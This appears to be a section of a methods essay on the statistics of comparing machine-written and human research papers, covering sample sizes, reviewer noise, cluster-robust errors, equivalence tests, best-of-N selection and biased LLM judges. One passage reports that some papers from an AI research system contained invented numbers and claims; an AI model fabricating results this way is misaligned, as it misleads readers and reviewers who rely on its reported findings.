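Halving the difference quadruples the number, so a quarter of a point takes about 425.

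By this standard, most of the published comparisons are too small. On SAR's scores, accepted papers were 0.25 points above rejected ones. If Claude Code's papers had been as good as the accepted papers, a study of ResearchArena's size would have found them significantly better than the rejected papers less than half the time. Google's machine-generated papers scored 0.1 points above accepted NeurIPS papers, in groups of 33 and 38 papers. Reliably detecting a lead that small would take about 600 papers in each group if SAR's scores varied as much as they did for FARS.

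### Noise from papers and noise from reviewers

Scores vary both because papers differ and because reviewers disagree. With *B* for the variance between papers, *W* for the variance between reviews of one paper and *k* reviews per paper, the variance of a paper's average is

*B* + *W* / *k*

Arbuzov and colleagues' first-round estimates for ICLR 2025 are 0.49 for *B* and 2.05 for *W*. The table shows what these estimates imply if scores are roughly normal.

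| Reviews per paper | Standard deviation of papers' averages | Papers at least two points above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 1.23 | 5.2% |
| 3 | 1.08 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| Unlimited | 0.70 | 0.2% |

Papers with one review are more likely to land at either end of the distribution, because no other score offsets an unusually generous or harsh reviewer. This probably helps explain why 14 of the 16 top-rated FARS papers had a single reviewer. If machine papers had one review each and human papers had four, the machine group would appear to have more than four times as many outstanding papers even if the groups were equally good. Giving both groups the same number of reviews avoids this problem, as does picking the same number at random from each paper when comparing the shares of outstanding papers.

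The best guess of a paper's quality is also closer to the mean than its score. The score's distance from the mean should be multiplied by

*B* / (*B* + *W* / *k*)

which is 0.19 for one review and 0.49 for four. A paper that a single reviewer rates three points above average is probably only about 0.6 points above average.

These estimates also show what the design in the last section could detect. With 60 papers per group and three reviews each, the standard error of the gap is

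√(2 × (0.49 + 2.05 / 3) / 60) = 0.20

The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 points. To have the same chance of detecting half a point, it would need 74 papers per group. That is fewer than the 106 calculated above because first-round averages vary less between papers than final averages do.

For estimating only the gap between averages, it is better to spread the same number of reviews over more papers. With 180 reviews per group, the standard error would be 0.17 for 180 papers with one review each, 0.20 for 60 papers with three, and 0.27 for 20 papers with nine. Using three reviews per paper instead of one makes the estimate slightly less precise, but it shows the upper tail much more clearly and lets the researchers estimate how much reviewers disagree.

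More reviews make sense when papers are expensive. For a fixed budget, the most precise average comes from about

*k* = √((cost of a paper / cost of a review) × (*W* / *B*))

reviews per paper. At $50 per review, that is about ten for FARS papers, which cost $1,120 each, and one for ResearchArena's $9 papers. Even unlimited reviews of three papers would only measure those three papers very precisely, and the system's next three could be quite different.

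The share of rating variance that comes from differences between papers, rather than between reviewers, depends on when reviewers give their ratings. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) fits an ordered-probit model to 134,912 ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025. The model assumes that each reviewer has an opinion on a continuous scale, which the form cuts into levels. It estimates the cut points from the data, so the numbers the conference prints beside the verdicts don't affect the result. Huang used final ratings and found that differences between papers account for 38% to 58% of the variance. Arbuzov and colleagues applied the same kind of model to first-round ratings from 2023 to 2027 and put the share at 19% to 27%.

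Reviewers' final ratings converge after discussion, and Huang acknowledges that the model treats this convergence as if it were information about the paper. In the model's simulations, two committees of four reviewers disagree on 21.9% of papers, versus 26.6% in the comparable NeurIPS 2021 data. The first-round figures are the better guide for a panel whose members don't confer.

### Counting papers instead of reviews

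Sixty papers with three reviews each give 180 ratings but not 180 independent pieces of evidence. Treating the ratings as independent makes the standard error too small, by a factor of

√(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between two reviews of the same paper. With three reviews and the first-round correlation of 0.19, the correct standard error is 18% larger. After rebuttal and discussion, Arbuzov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 among papers that stayed in the 2025 conference, which makes it 29% larger.

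The mistake is often worse elsewhere. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one for a reading test with many questions about each passage. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

The easiest correction is to average each paper's reviews and analyse the averages. A cluster bootstrap does much the same while keeping the individual ratings. It draws whole papers at random, with all their reviews, recalculates the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. It still needs a reasonable number of papers, because it can't create variety that the sample lacks.

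Each rater also scores several papers, so a harsh rater lowers several scores at once. A mixed-effects model can allow for both kinds of grouping. It describes rater *j*'s score for paper *i* as

*y*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *μ* + *βm*<sub>*i*</sub> + *p*<sub>*i*</sub> + *r*<sub>*j*</sub> + *e*<sub>*ij*</sub>

Here *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for a machine paper and 0 for a human one, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the paper's quality relative to its group, *r*<sub>*j*</sub> is the rater's generosity and *e*<sub>*ij*</sub> is everything else. The number to report is *β*, the gap between machine and human papers, with its confidence interval. An ordered-probit version of the model avoids treating the verdicts as evenly spaced.

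### No significant difference is not a tie

Claude Code's papers don't differ significantly in score from the rejected human papers or from the accepted ones. Their scores can't be equal to both, because the accepted and rejected papers do differ significantly from each other. A non-significant result may mean that two groups score about the same, or just that the study was too small to detect a difference.

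An equivalence test distinguishes the two. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual version, which uses two one-sided tests. Researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, say *d* points in either direction. They then use one test to try to rule out a difference above *d*, and the other to try to rule out a difference below −*d*. If both succeed at the 5% level, they can call the groups equivalent. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*d* and *d* gives the same result. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

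Zhang and colleagues concluded that Claude Code matched the average human submission on SAR's scores (5.45 against 5.42). The 90% interval for the difference is about −0.18 to 0.24. The two would therefore count as equivalent within a limit of 0.25 points, but a difference that size is not negligible, because it equals the gap between accepted and rejected papers on SAR. With a stricter limit of 0.1, the result is inconclusive. Even if the true difference were zero, a study would need about 840 papers in each group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.1 points.

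Human ratings are more spread out, so a wider limit is reasonable. With a limit of half a point and a standard deviation of 1.3, a study would need about 116 papers per group. No limit suits every study, and Tomek and colleagues recommend stating and justifying the choice. For conference papers, a sensible starting point is the difference in average score that would noticeably change the acceptance rate.

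A large study can also find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter. If the 90% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.08, the machine papers would score higher, but by less than the limit of 0.1.

### The best of many

The calculations so far assume that the papers are a random sample of what the system produces. If its developers publish only the best, the average score reflects their selection as well as the system's quality. If scores are roughly normal, the best of *N* independent papers is expected to score well above the mean.

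| Papers produced | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Some of that gain is luck. If six papers have one ICLR-style review each, the highest-rated paper will score about 2.0 points above the mean, but that paper will on average be only 0.4 points better than the mean. Researchers who select papers by score should therefore get new reviews of the chosen papers and report the new ratings.

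Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues disclosed enough in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) to measure the effect of selection. Their system starts from a published human paper and its code, looks for an improvement and writes a new paper about it. It produced six papers from each of three starting papers. For each set of six, one of the researchers read the papers, checked the results and code, and chose the best.

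DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers, gave the three chosen papers 6, 5 and 6.25, an average of 5.75. All 18 papers averaged 5.30, so selection raised the average by 0.45 points and increased the system's lead over its closest rival, Zochi, from 0.80 to 1.25 points.

In one set, the researcher chose a paper that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.50 but contained more invented numbers and claims. The selection therefore probably reduced fabrication more than it raised scores. Miyai and colleagues selected papers because other developers' public papers are often selected too. This is a fair reason, but nobody knows how strictly each developer chose.

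The samples are also tiny. The interval for the three chosen papers is 4.1 to 7.4. Zochi's average of 4.50 comes from two papers, with scores of 4 and 5, and its 95% interval is wider than the rating scale. The 18 papers provide less evidence than 18 independent papers would, since they all build on three starting papers.

The same problem occurs in public rankings of language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants before launching Llama 4, and shows by simulation that the best score rises with the number of variants. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) adds that the effect depends on how similar the variants are, since selecting among 27 identical models would gain nothing. Depending on their similarity, 27 variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

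The same applies to repeated attempts at one research idea. If the attempts' scores have a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, the expected gain in the table is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten attempts scores on average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.54.

Outsiders rarely know how many attempts there were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden attempts there could have been before a published lead stops being convincing. As a rough example with papers, suppose a company publishes one machine-written paper that scores 1.5 points above the human average, on a scale where papers' average scores have a standard deviation of 1. If its system were no better than the human authors, the best of about ten papers would be expected to score that high. So if the company might have generated ten, the score is weak evidence that its system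 is better.

Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that one model outranked the next on a public leaderboard. Even before any correction for selection, 391 of them lacked statistical support, so selection was not the main problem there.

### More papers don't correct a biased judge

A larger sample reduces random error but not a judge's bias. Suppose an LLM judge gives machine papers a 0.25-point bonus, about the gain from polishing in LLM-REVal, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.7.

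| Papers per group | 95% margin | Chance that the interval contains the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.61 | 87% |
| 40 | ±0.31 | 64% |
| 100 | ±0.19 | 29% |
| 1,000 | ±0.06 | Close to 0% |

A larger sample does not remove this bias; it only narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate. With ten papers per group, the interval is wide enough to include the true gap most of the time, but with a thousand it would almost certainly exclude it. If Claude Code's 0.11-point lead over rejected papers includes a 0.25-point bonus of this kind, the true gap is −0.14 points.

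Scoring more papers wouldn't restore the differences that SAR compresses either. Another 10,000 papers would give a more precise estimate of SAR's 0.25-point gap between accepted and rejected papers, but wouldn't bring it closer to the 1.52-point gap in human scores.

Agreement between judges doesn't rule out bias. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees can easily make consistent but arbitrary decisions. Two committees that accepted the papers with the shortest titles would agree every time. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR 2025 reviewers who changed their scores after the first round without learning anything new about the papers. The correlation between reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers whose true quality was in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

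Researchers can measure the bias by having people also score a random sample of each group. For each group, they calculate how far the judge's average is above the human raters' average. They then subtract the human papers' figure from the machine papers' figure, and subtract the result from the judge's overall gap between the groups. If the judge scores machine papers 1.0 points too high and human papers 0.75 too high, they reduce the gap by 0.25.

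The corrected gap then depends mostly on the papers that people scored. If the judge's scores correlate with the human averages at 0.5 within each group, even unlimited judge scores make the interval only 13% narrower than it would be with human ratings alone. A panel that rated 60 papers per group would get the same improvement by rating 80 per group instead.
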